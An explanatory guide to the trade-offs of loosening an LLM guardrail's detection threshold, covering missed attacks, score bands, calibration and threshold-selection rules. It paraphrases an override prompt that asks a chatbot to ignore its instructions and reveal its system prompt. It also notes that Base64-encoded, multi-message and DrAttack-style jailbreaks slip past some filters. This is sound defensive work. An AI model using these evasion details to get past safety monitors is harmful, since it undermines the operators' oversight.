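# Checking for missed attacks after loosening an LLM guardrail's confidence threshold

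## How a guardrail turns a score into a decision to block

A guardrail is a classifier that runs outside a large language model (LLM) and screens the text going into or coming out of it. It gives each text a score, usually for how likely the text is to be an attack, and blocks the text if the score reaches a cutoff called the threshold. No threshold separates attacks from harmless requests perfectly. When users complain that the guardrail blocks ordinary questions, operators often adjust the threshold to block less, which also lets through some attacks that the guardrail used to stop. Operators need to test for these missed attacks to learn which ones get through and how many, because the guardrail raises no alert when it misses one.

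Most of these filters look for prompt injection and jailbreaks, two kinds of attack that overlap. Prompt injection is text that an attacker writes to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce material its safety training should have made it refuse.

### Where the filters sit

An input filter examines the prompt before the model receives it, and an output filter examines the response before the user sees it. Many products use both. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a typical order in which Model Armor, Google's screening service, checks the prompt on its way to the model and the response on its way back.

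A filter's position limits what it can catch. An input filter can reject a request before the operator pays for an answer, as *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out, but it can check only the prompt. An output filter can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt, but only after the model has written it. Some guardrails instead read signals from inside the model while it runs, so people who rent the model through an ordinary API can't use them.

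The guardrail's score and threshold are separate from alignment, the training that teaches the model itself to refuse. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a comparison by the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, stresses that operators can change a guardrail without changing the model. Moving a threshold therefore does not change the model's own refusals.

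### From text to score to decision

SusFactor, a prompt filter from the AI security group 0DIN, is a convenient case to follow, since 0DIN's *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic* includes the code. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and print its hidden system prompt. The filter splits this text into tokens (words or fragments of words). A neural network called an encoder turns each token into a list of numbers, and the code averages these lists into one. A small second network reduces the average to two numbers, *h* for "harmless" and *a* for "attack". A standard function, the softmax, converts the pair into shares that add up to one, and the attack share is the score:

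score = e^a / (e^h + e^a)

The result is always between 0 and 1. 0DIN's sample reply for a suspicious prompt has a score of 0.997, which is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the application treats the prompt as an attack. A prompt that scored 0.49 would reach the model with no sign that the filter had nearly blocked it.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a filter that checks whether an assistant's actions fit what the user asked for, and it includes an example of a low score. The user wants to know the weather in Tokyo, and the assistant calls a weather function for Tokyo. The filter returns a confidence of 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.7, so it raises no flag.

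Scores from different filters are not on a common scale, even where they look alike, so a threshold copied from one filter to another loses its meaning. In Min and colleagues' set-up, GradSafe blocked a prompt when an average similarity between gradients (a measure of how the model's parameters would have to change to produce a compliant answer) exceeded 0.25. JBShield compared two separate similarities with thresholds of 0.037 and 0, and blocked only if each exceeded its threshold. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, had no adjustable threshold. It blocked a prompt whenever "unsafe" was more probable than "safe" as the next word, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 on the probability of "unsafe" when only those two words are considered.

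### Four outcomes and the rates that describe them

0DIN reports that SusFactor at its default threshold catches 88% of attacks and wrongly flags 9% of harmless prompts. If 10,000 prompts arrive and 1% are attacks, those rates produce the following counts.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 88 (true positives) | 12 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 891 (false positives) | 9,009 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
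| Total | 979 | 9,021 | 10,000 |

A false negative is the same thing as a missed attack. Five rates summarise the table:

- The **false positive rate (FPR)** is the share of harmless texts that the filter blocks: 891 / 9,900, or 9%.
- The **false negative rate (FNR)** is the share of attacks that it lets through: 12 / 100, or 12%.
- **Recall** is the share of attacks that it blocks, which is one minus the FNR: 88%.
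- **Precision** is the share of blocked texts that really are attacks: 88 / 979, or about 9%.
- The **base rate** is the share of all traffic that consists of attacks: 100 / 10,000, or 1%.

(That FPR and precision both come to 9% here is a coincidence.)

The FPR and the FNR each look at one row of the table, so they stay the same if attacks become rarer or more common, as long as the attacks and the harmless prompts themselves are of the same kind. Precision mixes the rows and does not stay the same. With *p* for the base rate, 0DIN gives it as:

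precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + FPR × (1 − p))

When 5% of prompts are attacks, the same filter at the same threshold has a precision of 34%. When 1% are attacks, it blocks about ten harmless prompts for every attack it stops. A filter can therefore do well on a test set that is half attacks and still annoy many users, which is a large part of why operators want it to block less.

Of the 9,021 prompts that the filter lets through, 12 are attacks, or about one in 750. Someone who reads a random hundred of these prompts will most likely find no attacks, and could easily conclude that the filter misses nothing.

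### A missed attack is not yet a successful one

An attack that gets past an input filter can still fail, because the model may refuse it. Before 10 March 2025, Unit 42 tested the guardrails of three cloud platforms with 123 jailbreak prompts that had succeeded in earlier tests. All three platforms ran the same underlying model, and every filter was on its strictest setting. The input filters missed 51, 11 and 9 of the prompts. The model then produced harmful output for 5 of the 51 and for none of the prompts missed on the other two platforms. Unit 42 also lists 65 prompts as blocked on the platform with 51 misses, which leaves seven unexplained. With the input filters off, the model refused 109 of the 123 prompts, and the platforms' output filters caught between 8 and 13 of the remaining 14.

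For each attack, Min and colleagues recorded whether the guardrail accepted it and whether a separate classifier judged the model's response harmful. Their pass-guardrail rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail accepted, which is the same as the FNR. Their attack success rate is the share that the guardrail accepted and that also led to a response judged harmful. For Llama Guard 3, the pass-guardrail rate averaged 38.7% across six families of attack, and the attack success rate averaged 7.1%.

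This result offers limited reassurance. With no guardrail, the success rate in the same experiment was only 11.0%. The model was already resisting most attacks, so a guardrail helps only if it blocks the ones that would otherwise succeed. JBShield blocked 23% of attacks on average but did not change the success rate in any of the six families, so every attack it blocked would have failed anyway.

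The attacks a filter misses can also be more dangerous than the average attack. In the largest family, 1,000 hand-written jailbreaks, the unguarded model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave a harmful response to 14.3%. Llama Guard let 336 of them through, and 96 of those (29%) succeeded, twice the rate for the whole family. An operator who multiplied the number of missed attacks by the model's general failure rate would have underestimated the harm by half. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is small and by now old, and another model would give different figures, but there is no good reason to assume that a model will refuse the attacks its filter misses at the same rate as other attacks.

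Attacks that bypass a guardrail also don't always cause harm when the LLM controls a robot. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that attacks got past a guardrail called RoboGuard 82.05% of the time but led to a physical hazard only 23.85% of the time, and attributes the difference to RoboGuard's ability to change the robot's plan afterwards. Both rates are useful for checking a threshold change, because the FNR measures the performance of the filter, which is the part that changed, and the success rate measures how often attacks lead to harm after the change.

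### Which way to turn the control

On a filter that blocks prompts at or above a set score, reducing false positives requires a higher threshold. 0DIN warns of the common misconception that lowering the threshold does this. Lowering SusFactor's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 makes it also block every prompt that scores between 0.3 and 0.5, including harmless ones. The Confidence Threshold slider in Future AGI's *Guardrail fires on the wrong requests*, a troubleshooting guide for another vendor's filters, works the same way. Raising it from its default of 0.8 makes a check catch less, and lowering it makes the check catch more.

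The misconception is understandable because some products have a strength setting, and lowering it does reduce false positives. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a filtering service from Amazon's cloud division AWS, rates its confidence that a text is harmful as none, low, medium or high, and the operator chooses a filter strength from the same four options. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a strength of Low blocks only text rated harmful with high confidence, while a strength of High blocks everything rated low or above. Turning the strength down therefore blocks less. The console instructions in AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* add to the confusion by placing this strength setting under the label "Set threshold".

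Lowering the threshold also blocks less when higher scores are better and the filter blocks low ones. Bedrock also has a filter of this kind, which checks for hallucinations (claims that a model makes up) by scoring how well a response is grounded in a source document. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, a threshold of 0.7 blocks responses scoring below 0.7, so raising the threshold blocks more. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024) gives an example with a threshold of 0.85. A model invented a credit-card transaction charge that was not in the bank's fee list, the response scored below 0.85 for grounding, and Bedrock blocked it.

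Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes the same arrangement on a filter that, unlike that check, looks for attacks. The filter scores prompts from 1 to 99, and low scores mean a likely attack. Operators write a rule that blocks scores below some number, and Cloudflare tells them to lower that number, say from 40 to 25, if legitimate prompts trigger the rule. According to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*, a value of 100 means that the service did not score the request. A rule that blocks only low scores lets all such requests through, wherever the operator sets the number.

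| Control | What a high value means | How to block less |
|---|---|---|
| SusFactor threshold, 0DIN | Only very suspicious prompts count as attacks | Raise it |
| Confidence Threshold, Future AGI | The check catches less | Raise it |
| Filter strength, AWS | Stricter filtering | Lower it |
| Grounding threshold, AWS | Responses must be better grounded to pass | Lower it |
| Cut-off for the injection score, Cloudflare | The rule covers more of the scale | Lower it |

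Whether raising a threshold makes a guardrail block more or less depends on the product, so it is safer to describe a change by its effect. To **loosen** a guardrail is to change its setting so that it blocks less, and to **tighten** it is to make it block more. If the documentation is unclear, an operator can identify the looser setting by running the same sample of texts at both settings and seeing which one blocks fewer.

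### A coarse control: Model Armor's three levels

Some products offer a few named levels instead of an adjustable number. Model Armor has three for its attack and content filters, and each sets the minimum confidence required to flag a text. **High** flags only texts the service rates as nearly certain violations. **Medium and above** also flags those rated as medium confidence, and **Low and above** adds anything with even a slight sign of a violation. High is therefore the loosest level and misses the most attacks, and Low and above is the tightest. When Google Cloud writes of lowering the threshold for a category with too little protection, it means making the filter tighter.

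These labels are the reverse of Bedrock's, where High is the strictest strength. Unit 42 found that the platforms it compared usually call their strictest level "Low", meaning a low tolerance for risk. A team that keeps the setting "High" when it moves from one service to the other switches from the strictest filter to the loosest, or the reverse.

Three levels also leave little room for adjustment. An operator using SusFactor can raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 and check the effect. On Model Armor, moving from "Medium and above" to "High" lets through every text the service rates as medium, and an operator who would accept only some of those texts has no setting in between.

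Some attacks get past Model Armor at any confidence level. It examines each prompt without the rest of the conversation, and it does not decode text in formats such as Base64, which writes data as strings of letters and digits. An attack spread over several messages, or an encoded one, may therefore score too low for even a stricter level to catch.

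## What changes when the threshold is loosened

Loosening the threshold moves the cutoff but doesn't change the score each text gets. Suppose an operator raises a filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. The filter still blocks a text that scores 0.9 and still lets through a text that scores 0.2. The outcome changes only for texts that score at least 0.5 but less than 0.7. This range between the old threshold and the new one is the **score band**.

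Loosening the threshold lets through every text in the band that was previously blocked. Harmless texts in the band stop being false positives, and attacks in the band become missed attacks. On the same traffic, loosening therefore can't increase false positives or reduce missed attacks. If a test seems to show the loosened filter catching an attack it missed before, something besides the threshold has changed, such as the model behind the filter or the way the software prepares a text for scoring.

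Filters that score the same text differently on different runs are a partial exception. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, tested a guardrail that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Two runs on the same input gave opposite verdicts for 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images. With such a filter, some texts outside the band also change outcome, in both directions, even if the threshold stays the same.

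### One million requests

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks and the rest are harmless. Loosening the threshold lowers the false positive rate from 2% to 0.5% and recall from 95% to 88%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 19,980 | 4,995 | −14,985 |
| Attacks blocked | 950 | 880 | −70 |
| Missed attacks | 50 | 120 | +70 |
| All blocked requests | 20,930 | 5,875 | −15,055 |
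| Precision | 4.5% | 15.0% | +10.5 points |

The band therefore holds 15,055 requests, of which 14,985 are harmless and 70 are attacks. Loosening the threshold removes three quarters of the false positives, which users will notice. It also more than doubles the number of missed attacks, which is easy to overlook because recall falls by only seven percentage points.

A dashboard of blocked requests would show only improvement. The filter blocks far fewer requests, and its precision, the share of blocked requests that are attacks, has more than tripled. Precision rises because attacks make up a smaller share of the band (0.5%) than of everything the filter used to block (4.5%). It can rise even when the filter becomes much worse at catching attacks. With the FPR at 0.5%, precision would still have risen slightly if recall had dropped from 95% to 24%.

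The 70 newly missed attacks don't appear on that dashboard. They are among the 994,125 requests that the filter now lets through, of which about one in 8,300 is an attack. In the band, the rate is one in 215, so reviewers of live traffic can find more attacks per request reviewed by sampling from there.

### The ROC curve

Each threshold gives an FPR and a recall. Plotting recall against FPR for every possible threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the filter blocks nothing and both rates are zero, to the top right, where the filter blocks everything. Loosening the filter moves it down and to the left along the curve. To get both a lower FPR and a higher recall, the operator needs a filter with a better curve.

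The slope of the curve between two thresholds is the recall lost divided by the FPR saved. Both quantities come from the band:

slope = (attacks in band / all attacks) / (harmless texts in band / all harmless texts)

In the example, the band contains 7% of the attacks (70 of 1,000) and 1.5% of the harmless requests (14,985 of 999,000), so the slope is 7% / 1.5%, or about 4.7. A slope of 1 would mean that texts in the band are no more likely to be attacks than texts picked at random from all the traffic.

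The mix of attacks and harmless requests in the band depends on how common attacks are in the traffic, although the slope, like the FPR and recall, does not. Multiplying the slope by the ratio of attacks to harmless requests in the traffic (1 to 999) gives a mix of one attack for every 214 harmless requests. If 1% of the traffic were attacks instead of 0.1%, the same change to the filter would let through one attack for every 21 harmless requests it freed.

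For a very narrow band, the slope is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a score in that band occurs among attacks as among harmless texts. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guardrail, LLaDA-Guard, around this idea. Its score is the difference between the text's log-likelihood given the label "unsafe" and its log-likelihood given the label "safe". If the likelihoods were exactly right, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test with the same FPR would catch more attacks.

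In that ideal case, a higher score always goes with a higher likelihood ratio, so the curve gets steeper towards the bottom left. The first reductions in FPR therefore add the fewest missed attacks, and each further reduction of the same size adds more. Real filters only approximate this pattern, but it is reasonable to expect. An operator who loosened a filter once and missed few extra attacks may miss more with a second step of the same size.

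### Measured trade-offs

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) measured recall at several FPRs for a safety classifier, based on Llama-3-8B, that wrote out its reasoning before classifying. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier averaged an FPR of 15.3% and a recall of 76.9% over nine test sets. Recall fell to 46.0% at an FPR of 5%, to 32.2% at 3% and to 13.8% at 1%. Each percentage point cut from the FPR therefore lowered recall by about 3 points at first, then 7, then 9.

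The number of additional attacks missed after loosening the threshold also varies widely between filters. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) ran open-source detectors on 11,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. All the attacks tried to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. One detector, part of a tool called Rebuff, uses a general-purpose language model to rate each prompt from 0 to 1. Another, part of a tool called Vigil, uses a small classifier trained to recognise prompt injection.

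| Detector | Threshold | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuff with GPT-4o | 0.752 | 0.868 | 0.021 |
| Rebuff with GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0.638 | 0.000 |
| Rebuff with GPT-3.5 | 0.802 | 0.914 | 0.499 |
| Rebuff with GPT-3.5 | 0.9 | 0.885 | 0.488 |
| Vigil's classifier | 0.98 | 0.986 | 0.050 |
| Vigil's classifier | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.014 |

For Rebuff with GPT-4o, raising the threshold from 0.752 to 0.9 removes all 21 false positives but lets through another 2,530 of the 11,000 attacks, a slope of 11. For Vigil, raising it from 0.98 to 0.999 removes 36 of 50 false positives and lets through another 198 attacks, a slope of 0.5. Vigil's trade-off is better, although its missed attacks still more than double, from 1.4% to 3.2%. Rebuff with GPT-3.5 gains almost nothing from the higher threshold. It still blocks nearly half of all harmless prompts, and another 3% of attacks get through.

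The size of a threshold increase is a poor guide to the share of false positives it removes. An increase of 0.019 removed 72% of Vigil's false positives, while an increase of 0.098 removed 2% of the false positives from Rebuff with GPT-3.5.

These tests are a limited guide to other deployments because they cover only one kind of attack, and 1,000 harmless prompts are too few to measure a very low FPR. About one time in twenty, a filter with a true FPR of 0.3% would produce no false positives in a sample of that size. On the 999,000 harmless requests in the earlier example, it would produce about 3,000 false positives.

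### Why average recall hides losses

In the million-request example, recall fell by seven points. The filter might now miss another 7% of every kind of attack, or it might miss all 70 attacks of one family that it used to catch in full, with no change for other families. Average recall is 88% in both cases.

The second possibility is realistic because attacks in the same family often resemble each other and can get nearly identical scores. If the threshold moves past those scores, the guardrail misses the whole family.

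*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that converts each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, which a small classifier turns into a probability that the prompt is harmful. The average score was 0.79 (standard deviation 0.04) for 60 attacks from the GCG family, 0.63 (0.05) for 100 Base64 attacks and 0.05 (0.008) for 60 attacks from the DrAttack family, so scores varied little within each family. At the default threshold of 0.25, the filter caught every GCG and Base64 attack and no DrAttack attacks.

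Ahmed and colleagues then tried a range of thresholds. Expressed as misses instead of recall, their results were:

| Threshold | DrAttack attacks missed (of 60) | FNR for harmful prompts in general |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 1.3% |
| 0.04 | 15 | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 25 | 2.4% |
| 0.06 | 40 | 3.0% |
| 0.07 | 60 | 3.5% |
| 0.25 (default) | 60 | 4.1% |

If an operator loosened this filter's threshold from 0.03 to 0.07, it would stop catching any DrAttack attacks, while the general FNR would rise by 2.2 points. Even the step from 0.03 to 0.04 would make it stop catching a quarter of the DrAttack family, with a 0.6-point rise in general FNR. The much larger step from 0.07 to 0.25 would add no DrAttack misses because the filter already misses them all at 0.07.

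The paper is rough, and some of its figures conflict. It puts most DrAttack scores between 0.019 and 0.023, which a threshold of 0.03 would miss, yet its table shows that threshold catching all of them. The average score of 0.05 does fit the table. General recall at the default threshold is 95.9% in one place and 99.1% in another. The paper also claims that none of 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027, so a threshold of 0.03 would cause no false positives. But it reports a precision of 95.2% at the default threshold, which means that about one in twenty blocked prompts was harmless and had scored at least 0.25. The claim that the lower threshold causes no false positives is therefore doubtful. The sharp drop for one attack family is more believable, although it is based on 60 prompts and the exact thresholds would not carry over to another filter.

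An update to the software around the filter can also change an attack family's scores, so a family that sits safely above the new threshold today may later fall below it. Reflex-Guard, for example, decodes Base64 text before scoring it. When Ahmed and colleagues switched this step off and left the threshold unchanged, the average score for Base64 attacks fell from 0.63 to 0.09 and recall fell from 100% to 7%.

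Detection rates often differ between attack families even where there is no sharp drop. One of Vigil's other detectors compares each prompt with a store of known attacks. Gakh and Bahsi measured its overall recall at 85.9%, but at nearly the same threshold it caught 100% of the attacks in one class and 55.9% in another. The average would not help an operator whose attackers prefer the class it catches less often. Attackers also tend to reuse a method once it works, so a family that was rare last month could become common after the filter stops catching it.

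### What the score means: calibration

A threshold of 0.9 means that the filter must be 90% sure before it blocks a text, but only if the filter is well calibrated. A well-calibrated filter's confidence matches how often it is right, so 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Confidence applies to either verdict, so a filter that gives a text a score of 0.03 is 97% confident that the text is harmless.

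The usual measure of how far a filter falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the filter's decisions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n_b* is the number of decisions in bin *b* and *N* is the total. If a filter makes 100 decisions with 95% confidence and gets 80 of them right, the gap in that bin is 15 percentage points.

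*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. In classifying prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 14.4%, and the original Llama Guard had the highest, at 28.5%. ECE varied widely between benchmarks, and Llama Guard's was 9.0% on one and 68.1% on another. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence, far more often than their accuracy justified.

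Calibration under jailbreaks was poor even where classification was good. On one set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. This is a problem for anyone who chooses a threshold by taking confidence scores at face value, because the scores are least reliable on the texts that matter most. When the filter is overconfident that an attack is harmless, the attack scores near zero, far below any range the operator is likely to be considering, so tightening the threshold a little won't catch it.

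More recent measurements are mixed. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a training method that reduced the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40%, but Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of roughly 23–29% on one benchmark afterwards. Granite Guardian, another family of guard models, was fairly well calibrated before this training. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. These studies used different test sets, so the figures don't establish a trend, but they suggest that newer designs can be better calibrated.

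The probability that a text scoring 0.9 is an attack depends on how common attacks are in live traffic, even if the score is well calibrated. Lek and colleagues convert their score to a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so 0.9 means a 90% chance of an attack, or odds of nine to one. If only one request in 1,000 is an attack, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of slightly less than 1%.

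### Recalibrating can move the threshold by accident

A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the filter's raw outputs by a constant *T* before the softmax turns them into a score. A *T* above 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle. Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so the ROC curve stays the same and the filter gets no better at telling attacks from harmless texts.

Recalibrating the filter changes what each threshold means. With *T* = 2, a text that used to score 0.9 scores 0.75. An operator who recalibrates and leaves the threshold at 0.9 has loosened it, because a text now exceeds 0.9 only if its old score was above about 0.988.

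Contextual calibration, which Liu and colleagues also tested, can move the threshold much further. It divides the probability of each label by the probability that the model gives that label when the input is blank. WildGuard rates a blank prompt as 99.5% safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199. A threshold of 0.5 after the correction corresponds to one of 0.005 before it, which makes the guardrail much stricter. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts rose from 14.4% to 24.1%, although the method helped most of the other models.

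Temperature scaling did not reliably fix calibration either. Liu and colleagues chose the temperature on one benchmark and applied it to the rest. Average expected calibration error on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3% for Llama Guard and from 14.4% to 14.0% for WildGuard, and stayed at 16.1% for Llama Guard 3.

Poor calibration can also make a threshold behave differently on new data. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that decides a case only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model. Its developers chose the threshold on development data, requiring the guardrail to decide 80% of cases. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, a version trained without their calibration method decided only 34%, 42% and 41%. A band that looks small on an operator's test set could likewise be much larger or smaller on live traffic.

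### When the scores are nearly all 0 or 1

Some filters give almost every text an extreme score. In the guardrail that Na tested, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one, so moving the threshold between those values can change the outcome for at most 0.2% of the texts. Harmless texts with a score of one stay blocked until the threshold is so high that attacks with the same score also get through. When Na required a false positive rate of 1%, the guardrail kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na's own filter, which doesn't write out any reasoning, had an expected calibration error of 4.3% and a smoother spread of scores. The comparison covers only one reasoning guardrail, and Na developed the competing filter.

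Chegini and colleagues independently found the same problem and traced it to the reasoning. They stopped a model at successive points in its reasoning and recorded the score it would have given at each. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. Such mistakes are as confident as correct verdicts, so no threshold can separate them. At an FPR of 1%, their fine-tuned classifier had a recall of 40.0% when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first. On one test set, recall with reasoning fell from 89.0% at the default threshold to zero. Yet reasoning improved overall accuracy, so a buyer who compared the two versions on accuracy alone would have picked the one that performs worse when the threshold is loosened.

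A threshold can sometimes be tuned even when most scores are extreme. Vigil's classifier scored 96.8% of attacks at 0.999 or more, but raising the threshold from 0.98 to 0.999 still removed most of the false positives. The useful differences were in the top 2% of the scale. If the filter reports enough decimal places, an operator can spread these scores out by converting them to log-odds, log(score / (1 − score)), which puts 0.98 at 3.9 and 0.999 at 6.9.

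Some tools don't report confidence scores. LLM Guard uses the same underlying classifier as Vigil, but Gakh and Bahsi found that it applies a fixed threshold of 0.92 internally and returns only 0 or 1. In its standard mode, it had a recall of 99.9% and a false positive rate of 12.7%. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 on the 0-or-1 output block the same inputs, so an operator has to change the tool's code to loosen the internal threshold.

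## Choosing a new threshold and a limit on missed attacks

An operator who wants fewer false positives first needs to know how the filter would perform at each candidate threshold. 0DIN recommends labelling a few hundred prompts from the application's own traffic as attacks or harmless, scoring them, and listing recall and FPR at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.99. It sets a minimum of 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, and suggests at least 1,000 of each to tell an FPR of 2% from one of 5%. The sample should exclude prompts from the filter's training data, because the filter will do better on them than on live traffic.

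If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a few hundred random prompts will probably contain none, so the operator has to collect attacks separately. The sample then has a much larger share of attacks than live traffic, which affects some rules for choosing a threshold.

### Five rules for picking a threshold

In the formulas below, *t* is the threshold, and higher values of *t* block less. The simplest rule sets a limit on the FPR, α, and takes the lowest threshold that meets it:

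lowest *t* such that FPR(*t*) ≤ α

Operators responding to complaints are likely to choose this rule. It is also the easiest one to follow without noticing a rise in the FNR, because the FNR isn't in the formula. The reasoning classifier that Chegini and colleagues tested missed 86% of attacks when its FPR was limited to 1%. SusFactor carries a similar risk. Most of its scores are close to 0 or 1, so small threshold changes around 0.5 have little effect, and 0DIN warns that a very low FPR requires a threshold near 0.99, which greatly reduces recall.

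A second rule takes the threshold with the highest F-beta score, which combines precision and recall. In terms of attacks blocked (TP), missed attacks (FN) and false positives (FP), the score is:

F_β = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

Setting β to 1 gives the F1 score. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) used F1 for a filter that screens what an AI agent reads from services such as Gmail and Slack. It chose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data (data set aside for such choices) and froze it before testing. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) set β to 0.2 to favour precision in a filter that reads a model's internal signals. β² is then 0.04, so a missed attack has one twenty-fifth the weight of a false positive in the score's denominator.

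The F-beta score depends on how common attacks are in the data. In the million-request example, where loosening cuts the FPR from 2% to 0.5% and recall from 95% to 88%, F1 rises from 0.087 to 0.256. On a test set that is half attacks, the same rates make F1 fall from 0.964 to 0.934. An operator using F1 would therefore loosen the filter based on live traffic but keep the old threshold based on the test set. Dingeto and Leeney's data had 660 attacks and 3,070 harmless texts, a far higher share of attacks than one in 1,000. When only one request in 1,000 is an attack, the score depends mostly on false positives, so F1 can improve even if the FNR rises a lot. In the example, β would have to exceed 13.5 for the old threshold to score higher.

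The Youden index gives the two error rates equal weight, and the operator takes the threshold where it is highest:

J(*t*) = recall(*t*) − FPR(*t*) = 1 − FNR(*t*) − FPR(*t*)

The index doesn't depend on the base rate. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, weighting the two rates equally makes one missed attack count as much as 999 false positives, which tends to favour a tight filter. Following the index can still raise the FNR if the FPR falls by more. For Vigil's classifier, the index calculated from Gakh and Bahsi's figures is 0.936 at a threshold of 0.98 and 0.954 at 0.999. An operator following the index would have loosened the filter and more than doubled its missed attacks.

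The expected-cost rule puts a price on each kind of error. If C_FN is the cost of a missed attack, C_FP the cost of a false positive and *p*₀ the base rate, the operator takes the threshold with the lowest average cost per request:

cost(*t*) = C_FN × *p*₀ × FNR(*t*) + C_FP × (1 − *p*₀) × FPR(*t*)

This formula includes missed attacks, so a rise in the FNR goes unnoticed only if the operator looks at the total alone. The total can also mislead if the costs or the base rate are badly wrong.

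The last rule is Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits the more serious error and minimises the other. For a guardrail, that means the lowest FPR subject to a cap on the FNR:

minimise FPR(*t*) subject to FNR(*t*) ≤ cap

Loosening a filter lowers the FPR and raises the FNR, so this rule picks the loosest threshold that keeps the FNR within the cap. It is the only one of the five rules that puts a firm limit on missed attacks, but it doesn't limit false positives. For Chegini and colleagues' classifier, a 10% cap on the FNR would have pushed the FPR even higher than the 15.3% at its default threshold, and an operator who can't accept that needs a better filter.

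The cap also needs a margin for sampling error. If 10 of 100 test attacks get through, the true FNR could easily be above 10%. To be 95% confident that the true FNR is no higher than 10%, the operator has to choose a threshold at which no more than four of the 100 get through.

The following table applies the rules to the two thresholds in the million-request example. Costs are in units of one false positive.

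| Rule | Old threshold | Looser threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of at most 1% | 2% | 0.5% | Looser |
| Highest F1, live traffic | 0.087 | 0.256 | Looser |
| Highest F1, half attacks | 0.964 | 0.934 | Old |
| Highest Youden index | 0.930 | 0.875 | Old |
| Lowest cost, missed attack costs 100 | 24,980 | 16,995 | Looser |
| Lowest cost, missed attack costs 300 | 34,980 | 40,995 | Old |
| FNR of at most 10% | 5% | 12% | Old |

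### What a missed attack has to cost

The expected-cost rule can also be worked out for a single text. Suppose the text has a probability *p* of being an attack, and correct decisions cost nothing. Letting the text through costs *p* × C_FN on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Blocking is at least as cheap when:

(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ *p* × (C_FP + C_FN). The filter should therefore block when:

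*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the filter should block texts that are at least 50% likely to be attacks. If a missed attack is 20 times as bad as a false positive, 0DIN's illustrative ratio, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

The formula works only if *p* is the real probability of an attack in live traffic, and even a well-calibrated score may not match that probability. On Lek and colleagues' scale, a text with a 4.8% chance of being an attack would score about 0.98 if one request in 1,000 were an attack, so a threshold of 0.048 would block far too much. When calibration is doubtful, it is safer to compare total costs at each threshold, using measured error rates and an estimated base rate, than to use the formula for *p*.

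In the million-request example, loosening the filter removes 14,985 false positives and adds 70 missed attacks. It pays if:

70 × C_FN < 14,985 × C_FP

The change is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about 214 false positives. This agrees with the rule for single texts, since about one in 215 texts in the score band is an attack.

An operator needs only a rough estimate of how many false positives are as bad as one missed attack. One who puts the number at 20 or 50 can loosen the filter, and one who puts it at 1,000 should not. The answer also depends on the base rate. If 1% of requests were attacks instead of 0.1%, the break-even point would fall from 214 false positives per missed attack to 21. An operator who can't tell which base rate applies can't be sure whether to loosen the filter if their estimate falls between those two numbers.

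The break-even figure is also an average over the whole band. Texts just above the old threshold are usually less likely to be attacks than texts just below the new one. If a missed attack is as bad as 300 false positives, the full change does more harm than good, but a smaller change might still be worthwhile. If it is as bad as 150, the full change is worthwhile, but a slightly smaller one might do more good.

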